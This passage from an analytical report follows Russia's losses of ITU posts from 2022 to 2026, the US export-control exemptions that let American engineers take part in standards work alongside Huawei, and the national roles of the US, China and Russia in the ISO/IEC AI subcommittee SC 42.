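Russia first tried to keep the draft off the agenda. According to the ITU's *Summary record of the inaugural plenary meeting* (2022), Russia argued that members had to submit contributions at least 14 days before a session, and that this one had arrived two days before, leaving other states no time to get instructions from their capitals. The ITU's legal adviser answered that the rule used the word "should", that its purpose was to allow time for translation, and that the draft already existed in all six official languages. The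 Council had apparently never rejected a late document. Russia then suggested leaving the subject to the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all 193 member states would have a say. China did not think the Council was an appropriate forum for discussing Ukraine. The chair, Saif Bin Ghelaita of the United Arab Emirates, put the draft on the agenda.

ITU's *Summary record of the fourth plenary meeting* (2022) covers the main debate, which took place on the afternoon of 24 March. France presented a revised text backed by 46 member states, 18 of them on the Council. Its title now referred only to assistance for Ukraine's telecommunication sector, but the text still named Russia and cited the UN General Assembly's resolution of 2 March on aggression against Ukraine.

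Russia said it supported the aid but objected to naming any country other than Ukraine, arguing that the ITU had no mandate to recognise the sides in a conflict or decide their roles. It added that the Council could act only on instructions from the Plenipotentiary Conference, and that the UN had sent the ITU no recommendation to carry out the General Assembly's resolution. Russia considered Resolution 34, an existing ITU resolution on countries in special need, the only proper basis for helping Ukraine. It would accept the rest if the sponsors removed the two references.

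China called for consensus and said the ITU should keep to its mandate and "refrain from taking any political stances". Supporters of the draft replied that the reference to Russia was a statement of fact about who had damaged the networks. One observer pointed out that the ITU's resolution on rebuilding Palestinian networks also cited General Assembly resolutions.

The legal adviser found no legal obstacle. The disputed reference was in the preamble, where it gave context, and not in the part that instructed the Secretary-General to act. Resolution 34 already authorised the Council to decide on help for countries in special need, so the Council was not exceeding its mandate.

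This answered Russia's claim about the Council's powers. But if a preamble needs no mandate of its own, a majority can attach a political judgment to almost any technical decision, as long as the instructions that follow are within the ITU's remit. Russia's offer would have given Ukraine the same practical help, but the sponsors had the votes to refuse it and wanted the ITU to put the cause of the damage on record.

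Bin Ghelaita then closed the debate and ruled that the Council had adopted the resolution. Russia protested that it had asked to speak before the ruling, and that the Council's rules required a separate cost estimate. The minutes contain no answer on the cost estimate. Russia asked for a secret ballot on the chair's ruling. The request needed the support of two other councillors, but neither China nor any other councillor supported it.

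The Council voted by show of hands instead, and upheld the ruling by 28 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Six of the 45 eligible delegations in the room did not take part. Russia had said it would not vote because it thought the chair had put the wrong question. It was challenging the closure of the debate, but the chair asked members whether they agreed that the resolution was adopted. The result therefore reflects views on both procedure and the text. Even so, at least ten Council members that had not sponsored the resolution voted to uphold its adoption, and China either abstained or did not vote.

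The text became Council Resolution 1408. The ITU set up a task force and a special fund under it, and began to assess the damage to Ukraine's networks. The resolution did not change Russia's membership or rights.

### Russia's complaint about a ban

The day before this vote, Rashid Ismailov, Russia's candidate to lead the ITU, spoke to UN correspondents in Geneva by video. According to The Geneva Observer's *ITU elections*, he said the ITU had violated its Constitution and Convention by deciding to ban Russian applications to its working groups.

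Ismailov was probably referring to the assembly's vote of 9 March, since the Council minutes for 21 and 24 March record no separate ban on Russian candidates. If so, "ban" overstates what happened. The assembly struck seven names from one list but adopted no rule about future nominees, and Russia went on to nominate people for later vacancies. Russia had already made the same legal argument at the assembly, that nothing in the criteria excludes a candidate for being Russian.

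Sanctions had also frozen Ismailov's bank account and credit cards, and the candidate had been unable to travel to Geneva. In May, RCC officials asked Rwanda's technology minister to help Russian delegates book hotels for an ITU conference in Kigali without paying in advance, because sanctions had disrupted their bank cards. Russia had an undisputed right to attend both events, but sanctions made it harder for its delegates to do so.

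### Defeat in Bucharest

The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Bucharest from 26 September to 14 October 2022. Ismailov ran for Secretary-General against one opponent, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who then ran the ITU's development bureau. On 29 September, Bogdan-Martin won 139 of 172 votes and Ismailov won 25.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) attributed Ismailov's defeat to Russia's weak diplomatic position after the invasion, its restrictions on the internet at home and its destruction of Ukrainian infrastructure. PISM thought the margin significant because the secret ballot gave states some freedom from both Russian and American pressure. Until recently, it added, Russia could persuade about half of the ITU's members to join its criticism of existing arrangements. But Bogdan-Martin was a strong candidate with long-standing contacts in the ITU, and might well have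 beaten a Russian in peacetime, though probably not by more than five to one.

Russia also lost its seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. The Soviet Union and then Russia had sat on the Council continuously since 1947, according to *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), an editorial in the Russian trade publication ComNews. The board's 12 part-time members rule on disputes between countries over radio frequencies, including complaints of interference.

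The war also affected the work of the ITU's staff. Resolution 1408 required a report on the damage in Ukraine, and on 23 September the EU's delegation in Geneva urged the ITU to release it in time for the conference. The Geneva Observer's *A guessing game around ITU* reported two explanations for the delay. Some diplomats blamed the outgoing Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, because China supported the Russian candidate. Others suspected that Washington wanted nothing published before the election. Both explanations have little support beyond suspicion. Zhao told the conference that the ITU could not finish the assessment while the fighting continued, which is at least plausible.

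Zhao gave that explanation on 10 October, in a debate that ITU's *Minutes of the thirteenth plenary meeting* (2022) reports in full. Members had pledged more than €100 million for Ukraine's networks. Ukraine then read a statement on behalf of 49 states, including itself. The statement declared that Russia had "lost its status as a credible partner for ITU activities" and condemned the Russian annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

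The statement had three more supporters than the Council resolution. The Bahamas, Ghana, Niger and Turkey, which had backed aid for Ukraine in March, did not join this much harsher statement, but seven countries that had not sponsored the resolution did, including Ecuador and Peru. Open condemnation of Russia had thus settled at about a quarter of the ITU's members, far fewer than had just voted for Bogdan-Martin.

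Russia did not oppose the report itself, but it asked why the ITU was favouring one country when 12 of its resolutions promised help to about 20, and it requested an equal account of all of them. It also submitted a formal reservation, in which it claimed that responsibility for telecommunications in the annexed regions had passed to Russia and reserved the right to ignore any conference decision that infringed its sovereignty. The claim concerned a central part of the ITU's technical work, because somebody has to assign frequencies and phone numbers in those regions and the ITU's members disagree about who has the right to do so.

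The conference noted the report. By the end of the meeting, which lasted an hour and 40 minutes, delegates had adopted 17 draft resolutions, including the conference's new resolution on AI and others on subjects from stolen phones to children's safety online. The minutes record no objections to them except requests to correct the Arabic or Spanish wording. Delegates who had just accused each other of aggression and provocation could evidently still approve texts they had negotiated beforehand.

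### A second block, then three appointments

Ukraine blocked Russian candidates again in 2024, this time for study group posts with terms from 2025 to 2028, according to h.ua's *Росія змагається за дві керівні посади в Міжнародному союзі електрозв'язку* (2026). The Ukrainian news site gives no vote count. If there was a vote, Ukraine could not have won it alone, so it presumably led a coalition much like the one in 2022. The 2024 exclusion came too late to be explained by the shock of the war's first weeks.

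Russia had more success on 27 November 2025, when the World Telecommunication Development Conference appointed three Russians as vice-chairs in the ITU's development sector, which helps poorer countries build and run networks. Their terms run from 2026 to 2029. The conference normally appoints a region's agreed candidates unless somebody objects, but this time it held a formal vote on the Russian nominees, and they won, according to RCC's *WTDC-25 Appoints Russian Experts to Key ITU-D Leadership Posts* (2025).

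The RCC also mentions, without explaining why, that European nominees faced a vote. Russia or states friendly to it may have challenged them in return. Some states may then have voted for both groups to end the quarrel, which would make the result less of an endorsement of Russia than it appears. In any case, European nominees, like Russian ones, were no longer accepted without a vote, as a region's candidates had been in the past.

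### Doha, November 2026

At the next Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, Russia tried to regain both of the seats it had lost. On the morning of the vote, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation by getting posts at UN* that diplomats thought Russia's chances were improving. Some states were rebuilding trade and security ties with Moscow and did not want to oppose it openly. A Western diplomat spoke of "Ukraine fatigue" and said that a Russian victory would show the country was "back in the multilateral system".

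On 16 November, four days after members re-elected Bogdan-Martin, Russia lost elections for both the Radio Regulations Board and the 48-member Council. Its candidate for the Board, Nikolay Varlamov, received 58 votes. The region's two seats went to Azerbaijan, with 111 votes, and Kazakhstan, with 70, as Reuters' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) reported. Georgia and Uzbekistan also ran. In the Council election, Russia received 72 votes, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026).

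Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk, Ukraine's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told Reuters that unless Russia stopped its aggression it would remain "isolated from main roads of international policy". Russia did not look very isolated in Doha, however. Leonid Konik, the editor of ComNews, who attended the conference, estimated that at least a thousand delegates came to Russia's campaign lunch, though many of their governments apparently voted for other candidates. Russia's next chance at either seat is in 2030.

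### Is resistance to Russia waning?

At first sight, the numbers support the diplomats, since Russia's vote rose from one reported count to the next.

| Date | Decision | Votes on Russia's side | Share of all ITU members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | Seven posts in standards work | 19 | 10% | Lost |
| 29 September 2022 | Secretary-General | 25 | 13% | Lost |
| 27 November 2025 | Three vice-chairs in the development sector | No count in the RCC's report | – | Won |
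| 16 November 2026 | Radio Regulations Board | 58 | 30% | Lost |
| 16 November 2026 | Council | 72 | 37% | Lost |

Much of this increase may come from the type of contest. In 2022, a state had to choose between Ismailov and Bogdan-Martin. In Doha, the three leading candidates for the Radio Regulations Board received a total of 239 votes. The ITU has only 194 members, so each state must have been able to vote for more than one candidate. A government could vote for both Russia and Azerbaijan, which makes a vote for Russia a much weaker sign of support than in 2022. A direct comparison would need Russia's 2022 totals for the same two seats.

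Defeat in Doha is not clear evidence of continued hostility either. Russia finished 12 votes behind Kazakhstan and would have taken the seat if seven states had switched their votes from Kazakhstan to Russia. Both winners are former Soviet republics, and a state could easily prefer them for ordinary regional reasons. The board also hears complaints about interference with satellite signals, and the ITU had already upheld complaints against Russia. A government that had lost interest in Ukraine might still not want Russia to help judge such cases.

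The November 2025 vote best supports the diplomats, though they had less reason to notice it. As in March 2022, members were mainly deciding whether to accept a region's nominees, not choosing between rivals. Russia lost the 2022 vote by 53 to 19 but won in 2025. However, the 2025 posts were junior and in a sector that matters most to developing countries, many of which never joined the condemnation of Russia. The European nominees may also have complicated the vote.

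The results suggest that resistance to Russia has weakened for minor posts that nobody else wants. Russia still loses contested elections for powerful posts, though sometimes narrowly. The diplomats' explanation could be correct despite these losses, because it concerns what governments are willing to do in public, and a state that no longer wants to criticise Moscow in a speech can still vote against it in a secret ballot.

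### Posts lost and rights kept

Russia lost only posts that other members had the power to give or withhold. It kept its treaty rights as a member state to speak and vote at conferences, nominate candidates, and submit proposals alone or with its region. Without a Council seat, it could no longer vote on the ITU's budget and strategy between conferences, but it may still have been able to speak at Council meetings, since Ukraine had no seat in March 2022 and argued its case as an observer. There is less evidence of how much Russian engineers have contributed to the study groups since 2022. They may have stayed just as active without Russian officers, or their employers may have seen less reason to send them.

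Drafting was fairly well insulated from politics, but leadership was only weakly insulated. This insulation also depended on Russia's weakness. The same method would be far more disruptive if governments used it in a conflict between the United States and China. In the March 2022 list, Russia had nominees in seven of the 13 bodies that the assembly was filling, and the United States had them in six. China had one in every body, including the chair of the study group on multimedia.

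## US export controls and Chinese companies in standards committees

US restrictions on Chinese companies have affected standards work through trade rules that limit what American engineers may tell certain foreign companies. This is less direct than the action against Russia in the ITU, where governments openly voted to withhold posts. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, some American companies stopped contributing to standards meetings, and the US Commerce Department spent the next five years trying to bring them back.

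### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people that it has specific reasons to consider a risk to US national security or foreign policy. On 16 May 2019 it added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 affiliates outside the United States. It added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 in August 2020. Anyone sending these companies goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needed a licence, and the bureau's policy was to refuse applications by default.

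Under these rules, "technology" includes know-how, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) confirms that it can take the form of "written or oral communication". Therefore, even without shipping any goods, an American engineer who explains an unpublished design to a Huawei engineer has released technology to a listed company.

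The Commerce Control List names the items that the US government considers sensitive. All other items under the regulations are classed as EAR99, and most foreign companies can receive them without a licence. Huawei's listing required a licence for EAR99 items too, so it restricted even know-how that the government did not consider sensitive.

Published information is outside the regulations, so anyone may discuss a finished standard that is on public sale. But a committee spends most of its time on drafts, and on engineers' reasons for changing them, which may draw on unpublished work. (ANSI's 2022 advice on meetings with Russians excluded "controlled information", and these rules define much of what that means.)

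### Eleven days at the IEEE

The IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States, publishes journals and writes standards, including those for Wi-Fi. On 22 May 2019, six days after the Huawei listing, it issued a statement on members from listed companies (IEEE 2019). An email telling journal editors to exclude Huawei colleagues from peer review then spread on Chinese social media. The IEEE confirmed the restriction on 29 May, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. It replaced its 22 May statement on 2 June (IEEE 2019).

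The restriction applied to journals, but the legal problem was much the same as in a standards committee, because a peer reviewer reads a manuscript before it is public. IEEE told members that it had wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk and possibly "significant penalties". It asked the US government how far the controls applied, and lifted the restriction after learning that they did not cover its publishing. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees peer review process* mentions a strong backlash from Chinese scientists, which probably made the question more urgent.

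The IEEE had followed a cautious reading of a new restriction until officials told it otherwise. The government had not ordered it to exclude anyone, and the reversal did not require a change in the law.

### Why American companies went quiet

Companies in standards committees had the same reasons for caution but no equally clear answer. An exporter can be liable even for an honest mistake. Many standards bodies do not require participants to disclose their employers, so an American engineer might not know whether anyone from a listed company was listening. A company's lawyers could avoid the risk by telling its engineers not to speak or not to attend.

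The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents US chip companies, told the Bureau of Industry and Security that US export controls had "particularly affected" its members' standards work. The bureau (2024) later acknowledged that US companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because companies on the Entity List took part. It also said that some standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

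This account is based largely on comments from industry, which has an interest in lighter controls. Of the 22 relevant comments the bureau received on its first standards rule, 18 came from associations and industry organisations. The bureau gave no count of missed meetings or withheld proposals, so the size of the withdrawal is unknown. It is credible that some companies withdrew, since many organisations described the same problem and the bureau, which is responsible for the controls, accepted that the controls had caused it.

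Huawei did not have to leave any of these committees. In a 2020 statement quoted by the International Trade Compliance Update, the Commerce Department referred to Huawei's "pervasive participation" in standards organisations. The restriction was meant to limit what Huawei received from Americans, but it also limited American influence over standards documents that Huawei was still helping to write.

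### The repair, from 2019 to 2024

The Commerce Department's temporary licence of 22 May 2019 let companies work with Huawei as far as necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognised standards body. In August the department removed that provision, reasoning that the existing rules on published information were enough, and posted an advisory opinion to explain them. It withdrew the opinion ten months later, when it issued a proper exemption.

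From 18 June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let Americans release certain technology to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates without a licence if the release was for developing or revising a standard in a "standards organization". The technology had to be EAR99 or on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, one of the lightest forms of control. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Announces New Rule Targeting Huawei to Facilitate U.S. Technology Standards Development* (2020), the purpose had to be standards development and not commerce.

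This exemption named only Huawei companies, so an American engineer could speak freely in front of Huawei but might still need a licence if another listed company was present. The exemption also did not cover software, and CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* notes that companies found the exemption's definitions confusing.

On 9 September 2022 the bureau extended the exemption to other companies on the Entity List and to software and some cryptography. It also replaced its definition of qualifying organisations with a definition of "standards-related activity". The standard had to be voluntary, and its developers had to intend to publish it. Tools for breaking encryption remained controlled, according to *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, a law firm's alert.

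The law firm Gesmer Updegrove, which had commented on the 2020 rule, welcomed the change in *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022) and thought most standards bodies could now let any listed company participate fully. But the 2022 exemption lifted only the ordinary Entity List requirement, leaving in place separate controls on military users and on Russia and Belarus. By 2024 the bureau had listed more than 400 entities under provisions the exemption did not cover. Companies still had to check who was present, and one organisation expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that listed companies might attend.

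The bureau accepted this criticism. Since 18 July 2024, the export regulations have not applied to technology and software that are released for a standards-related activity and meet the conditions, whoever receives them. The bureau also dropped the requirement that a standard be voluntary, after commenters pointed out that governments often make voluntary standards compulsory later. This helps AI standards, which regulators may want to write into law.

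| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Listed companies, unless another control applied | Any recipient |
| Material | EAR99 and anti-terrorism-only technology | Also software at the same levels, and some cryptography | Same as 2022 |
| Purpose | Developing or revising a standard in a "standards organization" | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard | Developing, adopting or applying any standard |
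| Publication | Not a separate condition | Developers must intend to publish | Standard already published, or intended for publication |
| Effect | No licence needed | No licence needed under the Entity List | Outside the export regulations |

More sensitive technology remained subject to export controls throughout. The exemption also excludes some useful conversations. Commenters had asked the bureau to cover general exchanges about emerging issues, and one warned that its members were losing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, but the 2024 definition still requires a link to a standard. An AI developer could not rely on the exemption to warn a listed company about a newly discovered danger merely because both belonged to the same committee.

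### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity* reproduces the section containing the exemption, which was still in the official text in June 2025. The bureau has since changed the rules around it.

On 29 September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least half. The rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), requires exporters to find out who owns the other parties to a transaction. Under the 2022 standards exemption, this would have been another reason to worry about who attended a meeting. It should matter little under the 2024 exemption, because qualifying material may go to any recipient, but it would still matter for a private conversation or joint project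 outside the exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended this affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027.

A rule of 19 November 2026 tightened controls on remote access to advanced chips and removed the separate export classification for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created that classification in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce the rule behind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the standards exemption among the main changes. The US government has therefore tightened its controls on Chinese computing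 without, so far, ending the exemption for standards work.

The exemption for standards work is an agency rule, not a statute or a treaty, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can amend it without advance notice or public consultation. All three versions took effect on the day they were published. In a serious crisis, the department could reimpose the restrictions American engineers faced in 2019 within a day, and ISO and the IEC would have no say.

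### The security argument

The bureau defends the exemption by arguing that the United States loses more by staying silent than by sharing "low-level" technology. It did not estimate the threat from giving up US leadership in standards or the risk of these releases, but it wrote in 2022 that the threat "outweighs" the risk and in 2024 that it "far outweighs" it.

A reasonable objection to the exemption is that it allows American experts to teach engineers at companies the government listed because officials saw specific grounds for concern. The bureau justified the affiliates rule by saying that listed companies could set up new firms to evade controls. A company prepared to do that might also use a committee to learn more than the draft requires. The definition of a standards-related activity could allow some of this, since it includes "implementing" and "applying" a standard as well as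 writing one.

The term "low-level" is also less reassuring for AI than for older technologies. EAR99 is a residual category, so it contains both ordinary knowledge and knowledge too new for officials to have classified. A method for getting dangerous information out of a model could fall under EAR99 because nobody has written a control for it.

Barrett reports concerns that the Chinese state rewards companies for sending experts and proposals to standards bodies, although he found no clear sign yet that any state had captured ISO or the IEC. He recommends giving experts clearer instructions on what they may discuss about technologies with military uses, which would address the security problem while still letting them take part.

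Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce official responsible for export administration, argued in 2022 that the rule still prevented transfers that "harm our national security", as HSToday reported. Much of what engineers release under the exemption will end up in a standard that anyone can buy, so withholding it would often only delay a listed company's access. But a listed company in the committee can also hear engineers explain failed approaches and the reasons for their choices, which a finished standard usually leaves out.

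The case for the exemption is stronger for AI safety work than it was for 5G. Huawei could use what it learned about 5G from an American company to become a better competitor. But Americans are also safer if a Chinese AI developer learns to detect a dangerous capability before releasing a model. This argument does not apply to tests that cannot be explained without also explaining how to do the harm.

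### May an American engineer explain a safety test to Huawei?

Suppose an engineer from a US AI developer and one from Huawei belong to the same SC 42 working group, which is drafting a standard for testing whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The US developer's engineer wants to explain a method in which two groups of novices attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks, one group with the model and the other without, and assessors compare the results.

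If a public paper already describes the whole method, the engineer can explain it without relying on the exemption. The exemption's conditions matter when the explanation includes unpublished knowledge, such as how many novices to recruit or which scoring rules proved unreliable.

The engineer's employer has to classify that material first, preferably before the meeting. General advice on study design and scoring is probably EAR99, which qualifies for the exemption. Details of how to grow or handle a dangerous pathogen may be on the control list for reasons other than anti-terrorism, in which case they don't qualify. The engineer may have to use a harmless substitute for the real laboratory task in an explanation.

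To be exempt, the release must also serve the standard. Explaining why the draft should require a larger control group clearly does. The bureau warned in 2022 that one-on-one discussions unrelated to a standards activity still needed a licence, but the exemption depends on the subject of a discussion, not where it takes place. The two engineers could discuss the draft's scoring rules over coffee, but a description of the developer's next model would not be exempt even if it came up during the formal session.

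An ordinary ISO/IEC standard easily meets the publication condition, because the bureau treats a standard as published even if people have to pay for it, provided that any interested member of the public can buy it. But the group might decide that parts of a test for dangerous capabilities are too hazardous to publish, and circulate them only to approved laboratories. A standard restricted in that way would probably not qualify for the exemption.

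However, the 2024 text requires only the standard to be public, not everything an engineer says while developing or applying it. An American could arguably explain a confidential set of test questions to help Huawei apply a published method, if the questions were EAR99.

If the material meets these conditions, the exemption applies even though Huawei is on the Entity List. It would still apply if the company had a military connection or an owner that the American did not know about. The exemption does not override the developer's own confidentiality rules or other US laws, such as Treasury sanctions or the State Department's controls on military technology.

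The American engineer may therefore explain the general method without a licence, as long as the group intends to publish the standard and the explanation contains no controlled biology. A lawyer can fairly easily approve a prepared presentation. The discussion afterwards is riskier. A Huawei engineer might reasonably ask why one laboratory task is a better sign of danger than another, and the American would have to decide on the spot whether the answer was still EAR99.

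## The United States, China and Russia in the joint subcommittee on AI

American and Chinese engineers already work together in SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI. The US national body runs it, and Chinese experts convene two of its five main working groups. Russia hosted the meeting that created SC 42 and was still nominating people for a role in its work in 2026, but the published lists of office-holders include no Russians.

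### From Vladivostok to Beijing

SC 42 belongs to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology. At its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, JTC 1 decided to create a subcommittee on AI and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, and ISO and the IEC finished approving it that May, according to the subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

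The delegates in Beijing also asked ISO's Technical Management Board to lift the exclusion of "societal concerns" from SC 42's original programme (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The board agreed, which gave SC 42 a much clearer mandate for work on ethics and the social effects of AI.

By September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating members and 26 observing members, about 15 per cent more national bodies than a year earlier. About a third of them came from developing countries. More than 800 experts were taking part, and the subcommittee had published 40 documents and was working on another 61. About 250 people attend its twice-yearly plenaries, half of them online. Since the pandemic it has met in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi.

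### The American posts

The United States has more formal power in SC 42 than any other country. ANSI holds the secretariats of both SC 42 and JTC 1, and SC 42's chair and committee manager are American. Of the 19 officers' posts SC 42 listed in September 2025, the United States and Ireland held four each, Japan three, the United Kingdom two, and six other countries, including China, one each.

The United States has since lost one of these posts to China. In September 2025 the convenor of the working group on data was an American, David Boyd, who ran its meetings and judged when its experts had reached consensus. Another American had held the post before Boyd. By December a Chinese expert held it, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC). The change may only reflect the end of a term,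 but it gave China the convenorship of two of the five main working groups.

The chair of SC 42 is a more important post and will probably change hands soon. In mid-2026, ISO listed Diab as chair until the end of 2027. By then Diab will have led SC 42 for about ten years, longer than the nine that the current Directives normally allow. ANSI will nominate the next chair, but just over a third of the JTC 1 P-members voting could reject an American if relations between the United States and China were very bad. ANSI would still hold the secretariat and could nominate someone from a third country.

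It is harder to tell whether American support for the work weakened in 2025 and 2026. SC 42's attendance figures are totals for all countries, so a fall in the number of US experts would not show if experts from other countries replaced them. A decline would fit an older trend. Barrett found that the United States has held fewer leadership posts in ISO since about 2015 and has also become a P-member of fewer committees.

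JTC 1's plenary in November 2025 was a small test of its political insulation, because it took place in Chengdu, in south-west China. In September ANSI, as JTC 1's secretariat, circulated SC 42's business plan for review at the meeting and asked for replies by 13 October, much as it would have done for a plenary anywhere else. It is unclear how many Americans travelled to Chengdu, how many joined online, and whether any worked for the US government.

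### China's mirror committee

The China Electronics Standardization Institute is the secretariat of China's mirror committee for SC 42. According to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), in July 2025 the committee had 62 expert members, 602 companies and other organisations as enterprise members, and 27 working groups, 12 of them created in 2024. Much of this capacity goes into Chinese national standards, on subjects from humanoid robots to AI chips, and only some of it into SC 42.

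At that time the mirror committee had 106 experts registered in SC 42, including 23 it had recruited in 2024. It planned to submit more proposals, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leadership roles in standards on AI governance, trustworthiness and data. Within six months a Chinese expert was running the data group.

*中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article in 人民日报海外版, the overseas edition of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, gives more recent figures from China's market regulator. China now has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI. Most of them work outside SC 42, where the regulator counts 155 registrations across all the working groups. Under the Chinese term it uses, each registration counts separately, so an expert who belongs to two groups may appear twice. The rise from 106 to 155 may therefore overstate how many people China has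 added since July 2025.

### The 78 standards and what it means to lead one

In November 2026 the regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 on general subjects, such as data governance and security, and 49 on particular industries, which 15 technical bodies had worked on. (By coincidence, China is also translating 78 of its national AI standards into other languages.)

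Only a small part of this total belongs to SC 42. As of December 2025, Chinese experts had led six of SC 42's published documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC. Many of the other documents in the total concern cities, factories, warehouses and water systems, where AI may be only one part of the subject. The total also seems to include unfinished work, since an official from the regulator gave as examples projects that ISO had only just approved.

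The six published documents also differ in formal status. Two are full International Standards, one on managing data quality and one on the architecture of knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, a less formal type of document that committees often use for subjects still developing. The other two are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements.

Leading a standard usually means proposing it and supplying the project leader or editor. The proposer chooses the subject and writes the outline or first draft, so everyone else starts by commenting on the proposer's structure and terms. The editor turns hundreds of comments into revised text, and learns early which countries object and what would satisfy them. A company whose engineer does this work can also prepare its products for the standard before its competitors do.

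But the leader cannot decide what the standard will contain. A Chinese-led standard must pass the same votes as an American or German one before publication, and may change a great deal in the process. The leader also cannot control who uses the standard. By July 2025, China had adopted only two of SC 42's standards, on AI terminology and management systems, as national standards. Neither was among the six that Chinese experts had led.

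Foreign adoption is better evidence of influence than the number of standards led. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the overseas edition of People's Daily that EU bodies had adopted the data-quality standard and that it had become an important reference for assessing compliance with the EU's AI rules. If so, Chinese experts have helped shape how European companies show that they obey European law. However, the standard is part of a data-quality series that SC 42 developed jointly, and Europeans could comment and vote on it like everyone else.

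### Russia's part

Russia was an active member of SC 42 before it invaded Ukraine, and its national body offered to host a plenary in St Petersburg. By 2020 the plan was firm and had a date, which later moved to October 2021. The pandemic then forced SC 42 to hold the meeting online, four months before the invasion.

In the spring of 2021, SC 42 had confirmed Vienna, Salerno, Sydney, St Petersburg and Tel Aviv as hosts. Vienna held its plenary in 2023, and Salerno and Sydney received new dates in 2026, but St Petersburg did not get another date. Neither it nor Tel Aviv was on the schedule that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published in November 2024. The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation for St Petersburg, but SC 42 had moved the meeting it planned for Tel Aviv to Berlin in April 2023, so hosts could also drop out for other reasons.

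ISO's March 2022 pause on Russian-led meetings probably affected few meetings in SC 42. No Russians appear in the lists of its present and former officers or in its lists of project editors confirmed between 2018 and 2020. Russia did not chair the subcommittee, run its secretariat or lead a working group, though it may have led newer projects.

SC 42 also avoided an early confrontation because it held its first two plenaries after the invasion entirely online, the first starting on 18 April 2022 and the second that autumn. JTC 1's published highlights of the April meeting list new projects and partner organisations but do not mention the war. SC 42 next met in person in Berlin in April 2023, 14 months into the war. The host, DIN, had condemned the invasion, but Russian experts could still take part remotely, without a German visa. It is unclear how many Russians attended the Berlin, Vienna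 and Versailles plenaries, either in person or online.

The evidence of Russian activity is firmer for 2026. ISO/TC 154, a committee on documents and data in commerce and administration, wanted liaison representatives for SC 42 and two other committees. A liaison representative carries information between committees and has no vote. The South Korean and Russian national bodies nominated candidates, and TC 154's members voted on them between 4 March and 2 April. Seven participating members approved the appointments, 12 abstained and none voted against, according to ISO/TC 154's *Appointment of the liaison representatives from TC 154* (2026).

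The 12 abstentions are hard to interpret. Some members may have been unwilling to endorse a Russian candidate, while others may have had no interest in a minor appointment. The resolution covered the Korean and Russian candidates together, so a member that objected only to the Russian could not vote against that candidate without also opposing the Korean. Still, four years into the war, no member voted against the resolution, whereas Ukraine and its supporters had fought Russian candidates in the ITU even for junior posts.

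The appointment has some practical use because ISO includes TC 154 among the committees that can read SC 42's documents, though Russia probably already has most of this access as a national body. The appointment also gives a Russian expert a recognised role in an American-run subcommittee, in a year when Russia lost both of the ITU elections it contested in Doha.

Outside ISO, Russia and China have also set up a working group on AI standards and conformity assessment, and are jointly studying ways to measure the abilities of large models, according to 人民日报海外版. This could help them bring shared positions to SC 42, and would give them somewhere else to work if they could no longer cooperate with Western countries there. But China also holds talks with Europe's AI standards committee on regulation and testing.

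### Can a country capture a committee by numbers?

Some Western analysts worry that China could take control of standards committees by sending more experts, making more proposals and seeking more posts than anyone else. China has expanded its role in ISO, from 21 secretariats and convenorships in 1998 to 373 in 2023, according to Barrett. Over the past two decades, the number of ISO committees and subcommittees of which it is a P-member rose from 465 to 763, more than any of the major Western powers.

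In SC 42, China's share depends heavily on what one counts. The figures below are from the second half of 2025.

| Measure in SC 42 | China | Total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes among P-members | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Registered experts | 106 | More than 800 | At most 13% |
| Published documents led | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Current projects led | 5 | 61 | 8% |
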